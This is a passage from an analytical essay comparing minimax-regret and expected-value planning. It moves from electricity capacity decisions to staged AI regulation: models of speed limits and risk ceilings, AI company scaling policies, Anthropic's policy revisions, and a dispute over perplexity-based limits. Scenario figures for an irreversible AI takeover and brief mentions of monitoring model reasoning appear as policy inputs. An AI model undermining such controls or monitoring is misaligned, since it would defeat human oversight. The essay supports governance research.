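The first term is the expected loss from power shortages, which falls as capacity grows, and the second is the price of the capacity. The number bᵢ is larger in scenarios with a greater risk of shortages, and λ sets how quickly extra capacity reduces that risk. The minimax-regret planner buys the same amount as an expected-cost planner whose average value of b is

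(b_max − b_min) / (ln b_max − ln b_min)

This formula contains only the largest and smallest values of b. A planner could add ten moderate scenarios without changing the result.

National Grid used least worst regret for this decision as well as for network upgrades. Its analysis had given a different capacity for each scenario and variant, and the EMR Panel, a group of experts reviewing the work, suggested the rule as a way to choose among them. Zachary examined the 2015 recommendation for the winter of 2019–20. It used 19 scenarios and variants, but two minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, determined the result. Together they led to a figure of 47.8 gigawatts, but National Grid recommended 47.9 because it considered only amounts that exactly met the reliability standard in one of the 19 cases.

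The choice of rule made little difference that year. An expected-cost planner who gave all 19 cases equal weight would have bought 48.0 gigawatts. Zachary attributes the similar results to the even spacing of the scenarios and the similar shapes of their regret curves, so the rules may not agree as closely in other years. Anderson and Zachary report that in 2021 a government-appointed expert panel raised concerns about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. NESO still used least worst regret for capacity in 2025, according to the Panel of Technical Experts (2025), but added a risk premium to the result that year.

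### The search for a replacement

National Grid first tried to modify the rule. After a trial in the previous year's assessment, NESO's 2021/22 methodology adopted "least worst weighted regret" to help the committee discuss marginal projects. The planners multiply each scenario's regret by a weight before finding the maximum, and vary the weights to see when the recommendation changes. Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, object that these weights are not probabilities in the usual sense and that the method would be hard to extend to a series of decisions.

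The unweighted minimax-regret rule does not generally assume that every scenario is equally likely, although NESO's 2025 methodology describes it that way. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options and three scenarios in which no set of probabilities would lead a planner who minimises expected cost to the minimax-regret choice.

NESO also had practical reasons to reconsider the rule. It was moving from a range of scenarios to a single pathway for the near term, and with only one scenario, minimax regret selects the cheapest option. NESO also needed to invest ahead of demand, and it thought the rule might be too cautious for that.

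*CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, February 2025) recommended that NESO replace least worst regret with robust Bayesian analysis in its new Centralised Strategic Network Plan. The planners would assign probabilities to the scenarios, find the option with the lowest expected cost, and vary the probabilities to see whether that option remained best or close to it. NESO's March 2025 methodology for an interim version of the plan still used least worst regret.

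Palmer and colleagues tested the two methods on data like those from an earlier network assessment, with five possible upgrades, 32 combinations and four scenarios. Least worst regret selected all five upgrades, with a worst regret of £1.5 million. That combination also had the lowest expected cost for 99.4% of the sets of probabilities they tried. When they increased the combination's cost in one scenario by £10 million, or 0.04%, least worst regret left out one upgrade.

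The example is less damaging to least worst regret than it appears from the 0.04% figure, because the added £10 million was more than six times the original worst regret and so was large compared with the differences that matter to the method. The alternative method's result changed too, with the same four upgrades now cheapest for 57% of the sets of probabilities. The alternative's advantage is that it showed how close the decision had become. But the 57% is a share of the sets of probabilities that the analysts chose to test, not the chance that the four upgrades are best.

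Dent and colleagues prefer the Bayesian approach partly because it can account for future decisions. This would address the stalled upgrade if the analyst allowed for years in which no answer arrives and the planners carried their updated probabilities from one year to the next. Palmer and colleagues suggest testing every possible set of probabilities when little evidence favours any scenario. If NESO did that afresh each year, what it had learned about the likelihood of the scenarios would again not influence the decision.

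## Economic models of staged AI regulation

NESO's planners recommend when an upgrade should proceed. An AI regulator has less control, because it must steer a company that knows more about the technology and may gain more from taking risks. Several recent economic models address how such a regulator should act in stages. None uses minimax regret, but some also cover whether the regulator will later want to carry out its plan.

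### A limit that moves with the evidence

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised 2025), Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that develops a technology in irreversible steps. Each step gives the company and the regulator evidence about whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The company learns at least as much as the regulator and accepts more risk, perhaps because it doesn't bear all the harm or is racing its competitors.

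The regulator starts with a single probability that the technology is harmful. It knows what kind of evidence it will receive, but not what the company will learn or how much risk the company will accept. It chooses the rule that gives society the best expected payoff in the worst case over those two unknowns.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an "adaptive sandbox", which lets the company develop the technology freely up to a limit. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop development if it ran the company itself with only its own evidence, and moves the limit as that evidence changes.

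In an invented example, a company can hold back an AI system, run a pilot or release the system fully.

*Illustration: society's payoff from releasing an AI system*

| | Beneficial | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 2 | −1 |
| Full release | 6 | −9 |

The company receives all of the benefit but bears only a third of the harm, so it prefers full release to a pilot once the probability of benefit passes 40%, while society should wait until it passes about 67%. Suppose both initially put this probability at 36%. With no further evidence, the company stops at the pilot, and society's expected payoff is 0.08.

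Suppose the pilot gives the company some private evidence. With a probability of 10%, the company learns that the system is harmful. Otherwise, the probability that the system is beneficial rises to 40%, just enough for the company to go ahead. Society's expected payoff falls to −2.8, so a little learning leaves society much worse off. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this kind of learning "weak optimism" and show that it is the worst kind for a regulator who sets no hard limit. It also arises naturally when the danger is a rare disaster, because every month without one makes the company slightly more confident.

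A limit at the pilot stage brings the payoff back to 0.08. If the regulator also gets evidence, it can raise the payoff further by moving the limit. Suppose the pilot has a 40% chance of raising the regulator's probability of benefit to 75% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%. Lifting the limit only after the good result raises society's expected payoff to 0.48.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof compares the sandbox with direct control, in which the regulator makes the company's decisions using its own evidence. No rule can guarantee more than direct control does, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no rule can do better.

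The sandbox always does at least as well as direct control. If the company reaches the limit, the result is the same. If it stops earlier, it must have seen something discouraging, and society, which is more cautious, would also want to stop on that evidence. In the example, a company that knew from the start whether the system was beneficial would run the pilot only if it was, and society's expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.72.

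A tax cannot replace the limit, because a company with enough appetite for risk would pay it and carry on. If a regulator kept the limit but rewarded the company for approaching it, the worst-case guarantee would be just as strong, but the company would respond less to bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the sandbox does at least as well as such a rule for every possible company, and better for some. They see a real example in a legal review of financial sandboxes, which found that regulators had come to promote the products they were supposed to be testing.

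### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add time to the model. A company can learn by scaling the technology up (learning by doing) or by keeping the scale fixed while evidence arrives (learning by waiting). Learning by doing risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can withdraw, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. Some evidence may need both scale and time, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for a long time.

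The rule becomes an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date. The regulator again works out how fast it would go if it were in charge, and adjusts the cap as its own evidence comes in. The paper's Theorem 1 shows that no rule has a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company may learn and however much more risk it accepts.

The proof is harder than before because a company may now have another reason to stay below the cap. It may hold back this year to see what it learns by next year, and society then loses some benefits in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society still comes out ahead on average, using the inequality

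society's gain from going slower ≥ (company's gain from going slower) / c

Here c is the value the company places on the first unit of benefit to society. Going faster adds benefits if the technology is good and harm if it is bad. The company gives each unit of benefit a weight of at least c and each unit of harm a weight of at most c, so going slower is less attractive to the company than to society, and if the company gains from going slower, society must gain too.

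Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator has a reason to abandon the rule later. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, at every later point, no other way of continuing is at least as good for every possible company and better for some. The speed limit is time-consistent because, from any point on, its remaining caps are the ones the regulator would choose if it took control then, so no alternative is better when the company has no extra knowledge.

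If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only rule that both passes the test and has the best worst-case guarantee. Any other rule with that guarantee must set the same caps and cannot penalise the company for reaching them, so it can differ only by rewarding the company for going further. Partway through, the regulator would do better to cancel the remaining reward, because companies with bad news would then stop sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo repeat this argument backwards from the last date and the highest level until no rewards are left.

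### What the guarantee does not cover

The speed limit has the best worst-case payoff, but it doesn't necessarily have the smallest maximum regret. Suppose that in the example a full release of a beneficial system is worth 12 instead of 6, and that the regulator gets no evidence of its own. The company may know no more than the regulator, or it may know the truth from the start.

*Illustration: society's expected payoff when a beneficial full release is worth 12*

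| | Company knows no more than the regulator | Company knows the truth | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at the pilot | 0.08 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| No limit | −1.44 | 4.32 | 1.52 |

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator sets the limit because its worst payoff is then 0.08, rather than −1.44 without the limit. A regret-minimising regulator sets no limit, because a limit would waste too much if the company knew the system was safe.

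Their test of time-consistency is also weaker than the dynamic consistency that regret-minimisers lack. A policy passes if no other continuation is better in every case. Suppose the regulator has set the limit, the company has run the pilot, and the regulator now recalculates regret. A company that knew the system was harmful would not have started, so an informed company must know that it is beneficial. The maximum regret is then 10 for keeping the limit and 1.52 for lifting it, so the regulator lifts it. The limit would still count as time-consistent, because keeping it is better if the company has no extra knowledge.

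A regulator who keeps using worst-case payoff has no such temptation, as Koh and Sanguanmoo note in their earlier paper. This is because the worst case at every stage is a company that knows no more than the regulator, so the regulator in effect maximises expected value using its own probabilities. The reversals in earlier sections occurred because the worst case changed.

This depends on the regulator starting with a single probability of danger. If its advisers put the probability of benefit anywhere between 20% and 70%, the original example has no single answer, because the regulator should allow no release at 20% and a full release at 70%. Experts disagree about AI at least this much, and the theorems don't cover how a regulator should combine their views.

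### Proposals for pacing AI development

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives more concrete options for slowing AI development. The project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, proposes four:

- **Pause:** companies temporarily stop improving their most advanced models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares:** companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. They publish the code and results of that research, which removes most of the incentive to disguise other work as safety research.
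- **Older models:** companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- **Risk cap:** independent assessors estimate the danger from each company, which must stay below a limit such as a 1% existential risk per month.

The project would start with the simplest measures and move towards the risk cap, choosing either the minimum shares or the older-models rule along the way. Fixed shares provide most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. In the project's view, time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. A risk cap could concentrate the delay in that later period, but it would also depend on the assessors' judgement, so a hostile or incompetent government could misuse it more easily.

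The project is confident that strict pacing should begin by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing would help today, but all support a moderate trial now.

The project illustrates a risk cap with numbers given "for the sake of example". In this example, AI takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to a system that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which a risk cap reduces to about 40%. The project separately estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

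### Promising both safety and speed

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on danger and a limit on delay. Keeping either promise depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In Gan's model, the regulator must commit to a rule before finding out, and the rule must satisfy both limits at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot exclude.

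The model follows one AI lab, which divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, research on more capable AI and safety research. At full speed their shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Danger takes the form of a hazard, the rate per month at which catastrophe arrives if it has not happened yet:

hazard = (danger from running the current model + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

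Slower development reduces the monthly danger from advancing but not the total, and it lengthens the time spent running each model. Slowing down therefore helps only if the lab uses the time to build its stock of safety knowledge, S, or if later progress is fast enough to make up for the slowdown.

Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling on this hazard is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Gan assumes that each month of safety research at its usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Putting all computing power into safety multiplies the rate of learning by only about 2.7, because returns diminish.

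*Gan's minimum time for meeting the ceiling*

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final hazard relative to the ceiling | 2.82 / 0.0492 | about 57 |
| Number of times the hazard must halve | log₂ 57 | about 5.8 |
| Shortest time for each halving | 0.693 / 0.236 | about 2.9 months |
| Shortest time for all of them | 5.84 × 2.94 | about 17.2 months |
| Time available | 18 + 12 | 30 months |

The 30-month ceiling is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the 12 months the rival would need to catch up. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum is 17.2 months and the ceiling is achievable. If it is only half as productive, the minimum doubles to more than 34 months and no rule can meet both limits. The minimum equals the ceiling when productivity is 17.2/30, or 57%, of what Gan assumes.

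A lab that put all its computing power into safety research would never develop the final model. Gan therefore proposes a policy that avoids this problem, called "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, and its AI gets no more capable. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original 18-month development path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety research.

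Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At 69%, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. At full productivity, it would leave a 2% risk, compared with 75% for proceeding at full speed.

The policy reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13%. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss is this small only because most of the value comes later, when computing power has grown and the lab has its best model. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning would reduce the value by only 4.1%, but it would leave an 8% risk even at that level.

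A monthly ceiling protects less than it may appear to. A lab that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The learn-then-replay policy is much safer because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and 40% risks and the one-year lead from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and describes the results as a scenario, not an estimate. The productivity of safety research is based even less directly on evidence, because Gan inferred it from the two risk figures. A 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and a 40% risk to 0.511. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share, would account for the difference, which requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of later hazard.

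The conclusion depends on the project's 40% guess. If the guess had been 60%, the same method would give a minimum of more than 31 months and the same ceiling, so no policy could keep both promises, even at the assumed productivity. Gan concludes that regulators most need evidence about how much safety research reduces danger and how well its results carry over to stronger models.

Such evidence might arrive during the year of learning, but Gan's policy fixes the later shares in advance. Suppose the regulator had prepared for productivity as low as 69% and then discovered, after the first year, that it was 100%. Under Gan's equations, the lab could meet the ceiling with about 11% of its computing power in safety research instead of 87.5%, which would leave about 77% for customers. A plan that adjusted the shares after this discovery would keep the same guarantee with less loss of service.

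If safety research achieved nothing in Gan's scenario, minimum shares that use the full year of delay would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule requiring older models would raise it by 16.8, because both make the lab run dangerous models for longer. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the lab would have more computing power when it resumed and would pass through the dangerous stages faster. That result assumes that the danger from each advance does not depend on how suddenly it happens, but many people worry about pauses because fast catch-up might be more dangerous.

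### When a later pause is worth more

Expected-value models also differ on when to wait, largely because they are built on different assumptions about how society learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo contrast Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2024 model, in which society learns about a technology's harms as time passes, with Joshua Gans's 2025 model, in which society learns by using the technology. In both, the evidence is public and everyone knows how it will arrive.

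In the pilot example, suppose a full release is again worth 6. If society can learn the truth by waiting, it releases the system only if it is beneficial, and the expected payoff is 2.16 before subtracting the loss from delay. If only a pilot can reveal the truth, the expected payoff is 1.52, because society suffers the pilot's harm when the system is bad. Waiting is therefore better than a pilot if it reveals the truth and the loss from delay is less than 0.64. If waiting reveals nothing, the pilot is better.

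In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence from the point of view of people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it arrives safely and cures ageing. Under these assumptions, launching immediately is better for them than never launching unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97%.

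It is more useful to compare launching now with launching later. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5% of them die each year. If launching now has a 20% risk and another year of safety work would cut it to 18%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%. This is also a relative gain of 2.5%, so waiting roughly breaks even. Waiting is worthwhile if the starting risk is 50%, because the same proportional cut in risk raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, but it isn't worthwhile if the starting risk is 5%.

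Bostrom argues that the best time to pause is often after a lab has a system ready to launch, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. He assumes that progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then much slower. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years, and it can be worth speeding up earlier development to reach the pause sooner. The result depends heavily on the early burst of progress, which Bostrom does not measure.

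Gan finds that a later pause needs two conditions at once. The value of pausing for a month is approximately

(safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard while waiting

In the main scenario, the value of pausing is highest at the start and turns negative after about 16 months, when the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to protect. A 12-month pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The best time to start the pause moves to about month 9 if safety research triples in productivity as AI improves and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. Even then, waiting instead of pausing at once lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%.

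A lab that pauses too late can also break its promise to stay under a ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.15 a month, the best pause under the same two conditions would start at month 13.5. Starting earlier would leave the final models with too little protection, and after month 15.8 the lab would already have broken the ceiling. At the scenario's actual ceiling, no single 12-month pause of this kind is enough.

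Bostrom's plan can also respond to tests. In one version, a system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk. The average risk starts at 50%. Ignoring any safety work between tests, one pass would lower it to about 20% and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The planner therefore launches early after repeated passes and waits after failures. A regret-minimiser who considered every starting probability would learn nothing from the same tests.

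### Who must commit, and who can respond

The models differ in whether the regulator has to bind itself and in how they treat competitors.

*Commitment and rivals in the models*

| | Must the regulator commit? | How rivals enter |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | No, by their test of time-consistency | Competition makes the company accept more risk |
| Gan | Yes, before productivity is known | A fixed limit on delay |
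| Bostrom | No, if the planner updates one set of probabilities | Not in the timing calculations |

According to Gan's literature survey, the models by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans also leave out strategic rivals. The planners in these models use one set of probabilities, so a planner in full control would not reverse its preferences. A plan can still fail for other reasons, and Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results affect the launch.

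Koh and Sanguanmoo's treatment of rivals works for companies under the same regulator, but doesn't cover a foreign company that is free to ignore the speed limit and overtake them. Gan's fixed deadline allows for a foreign rival, but not for one that speeds up when the leader slows down.

If the rival needed six months to catch up instead of twelve, the lab would have a shorter deadline of 24 months in all. Keeping both promises would then require at least 72% of the assumed productivity instead of 57%, and learn-then-replay would require about 91% instead of 69%. If the regulator discovered the shorter deadline six months into its year of learning, it would have to either resume development at once with less protection than planned or let the rival catch up.

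The AI Futures Project's plan would let the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and relax the risk cap if China accelerated. As with the Dutch Delta Programme, outsiders could judge such a change only if the government had said in advance what evidence of Chinese progress would justify it.

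## Signposts and triggers in current AI policy

Several AI companies already follow staged plans with triggers, and they have revised those plans more than once. The plans usually rely on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to introduce certain safeguards if its models become capable of some dangerous task. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on this idea in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, as Anthropic (2026) recounts when announcing the policy's third version.

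### Triggers that companies set for themselves

The signpost in such a commitment is usually a set of tests, and the trigger is a level of capability. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), specifying the early levels in detail and leaving the later ones largely undefined until more capable models came closer. ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, is mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

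OpenAI's triggers are "High" and "Critical" levels of risk, and Google DeepMind's are "Critical Capability Levels". Mengesha credits the companies with firm commitments to withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing, but objects that each trigger covers only one kind of hazard within one company. A cyberattack that compromised safety controls in a biology laboratory might not set off any of them.

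Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, has four capability thresholds. The most demanding concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI makes two years of normal progress in one year and automation plausibly explains much of the speedup. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a year at double pace would multiply it by 81.

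Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version of the policy by the day it takes effect, so it can change a trigger without advance notice.

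### Laws that set dates

Legislators have begun to require such frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish theirs and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). These laws give governments evidence for later decisions, but they don't set a capability level at which a developer must slow down.

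Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expect the European Union's AI Act of 2024 to be difficult to amend, but regulators can change parts of it through secondary legislation, technical standards and a code of practice. An American executive order is much easier to undo. President Biden's order of October 2023 included binding reporting requirements, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

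Kolt and colleagues compared these and other frameworks and found that their provisions for revision don't specify what information would justify a revision. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would have to learn before adding an application to the Act's list of high-risk systems or removing one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would regulate AI development directly. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

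*Some current and proposed triggers*

| | Signpost and trigger | Action | Timing | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of chemical or biological weapon | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain ASL-3 safeguards or better | Active since May 2025 | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Models could replace its researchers, or progress doubles | Stronger security, activity logs, outside review of risk reports | Analysis within 30 days for a significantly riskier internal model | Anthropic's board |
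| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Report it | 15 days and 72 hours | State legislatures |
| Amodei's proposed speed limit | A significantly more capable model | Keep it out of AI research | 60 to 90 days at first | An agency could extend the wait |

Unlike the other triggers, the waiting period ends on a date. Unless the agency extends it, the company may then use the model, whatever the tests have shown. A fixed date makes the rule easy to apply, but the wait protects people only if someone uses it to look for problems and has the power to act on them.

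### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Anthropic removed this requirement in a February 2026 update, which Williams and Freund call the policy's most significant yet in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In two situations, it commits to delaying its own models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at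 least as good as theirs. It makes no commitment to delay if a careless competitor is close behind.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its tests proved harder to interpret than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

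Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help coordinate the strictest safeguards by the time they were needed. The company cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. In regret terms, the plan relied on an option that never became available.

Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet, so the company was preparing for what competitors might do.

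The policy's aim also changed. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, but it now emphasises the total risk from all developers. In pathways planning, this would be a change of objective, which can move a tipping point even if nothing else changes.

None of this is evidence that regret guided the decision. A regret-minimiser can become bolder when an option lapses, even if the value of the remaining options has not changed. But Anthropic argues that pausing alone would achieve less than pausing together, which changes the payoff of pausing.

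In the two-option AI table, suppose restricting in the dangerous state yields −4 if rivals also restrict, but −9 if they carry on. An expected-value planner who expects rivals to carry on restricts only if the probability of danger is above 80%, compared with 40% if it expects them to restrict. A regret-minimiser who expects rivals to carry on proceeds, because its maximum regret is 1 for proceeding and 4 for restricting. Either planner could therefore drop the pause, and an outsider could not tell from the decision which rule it had used.

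The timing also differs from that of a typical preference reversal, because Anthropic rewrote the rule before its models reached the highest levels. It did so partly because it doubted that it could meet the requirements for those levels on its own. This resembles Strotz's sophisticated planner, who drops a plan they don't expect to carry out. The February revision replaced the original plan rather than using its clause about competitors, which already allowed Anthropic to lower safeguards.

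Many outsiders see this as a broken commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider any such commitment by an AI company worthless. Whether or not that is fair, the revision makes it harder for a company to convince competitors that it will stop at a trigger, and convincing them is one of the main reasons to announce a trigger.

### Smaller changes to the triggers

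Anthropic's change log also includes two less prominent revisions. Both removed parts of the policy that fixed a trigger before the evidence arrived. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. It said the commitment would add needless complexity because capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels.

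On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It activated ASL-3 the same month. Anthropic argued that the weapons scenarios behind the standard involve many people using unguarded models, and that a jailbreak is more likely to lead to this than theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but a company that simply found the broader standard too expensive might have made the same change at the same time.

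In July 2026 Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold so that it is not crossed unless the overall pace of progress rises. If progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, and AI keeps it at the former pace, then AI has doubled the rate of progress but the threshold is not crossed. The company says it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this hard to define in measurable terms. Fewer situations would now set off the trigger, although Anthropic reported no new evidence about danger and no change in its aims.

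Other recent changes have been towards more caution. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the policies Anthropic and other safety advocates had favoured, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, were ways to preserve options and prepare for a fast reaction later, but were not enough. By September he was calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving as one reason that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. This is the clearest case of an author attributing a revision to new evidence.

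### Measuring a moving target

In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, and is now up to 27 hours for public models. If that rate continued, AI would advance a long way during the delays built into current policies.

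*Illustration: growth in task length during a delay, if it doubles every 3.6 months*

| Delay | Growth |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed legal wait) | 46% to 77% |
| 6 months (longest gap between Anthropic's risk reports) | about 3 times |
| 1 year | about 10 times |
| 18 months (roughly the time from signing Illinois's law to the year of its first audits) | 32 times |

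A government with a long lead time therefore has to act on an early trigger. Suppose it wants a restriction in force before AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours. If passing and implementing the law takes a year, and the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold in that time, the government has to start when AI reaches about 16 hours, which public models have already passed. If task length instead doubled every seven months, the government could wait until about 49 hours. The right trigger can differ by a factor of three depending on the growth rate alone.

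Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei made a similar point in June, contrasting AI's "lightning pace" with slow legislation. He called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Such a law would shorten the lead time for a later restriction, because the testing system would already be running when a government decided to impose one.

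### The dispute over perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a signpost companies could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

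OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, these figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

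He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of such a milestone, a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and people's abilities improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

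Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with his company's own loss figures. He pointed out that each company tests on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which also skews the comparison. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6, and the second seems much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this, but every company would have to keep that text out of its training data.

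Kaplan's more serious objection is that the signpost can fail to detect danger. After this first stage of training, companies improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on loss alone would treat them as equal. It would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

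This is the trade-off between relevance and observability that Raso and colleagues describe for flood signposts. A company can measure loss precisely, but loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more directly related to the danger, but the company has had to redefine it twice in 2026. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" allows for a signpost that combines several measures, though the companies would then need to agree on how to combine them.

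An imprecise trigger may still be better than none. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they don't know where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses even among players who want it to succeed. A limit that everyone can see gives each company some reason to expect the others to stop there. According to the Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI proposal includes outside verification. Kaplan suggests embedding evaluators in the companies.

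### How much a short wait achieves

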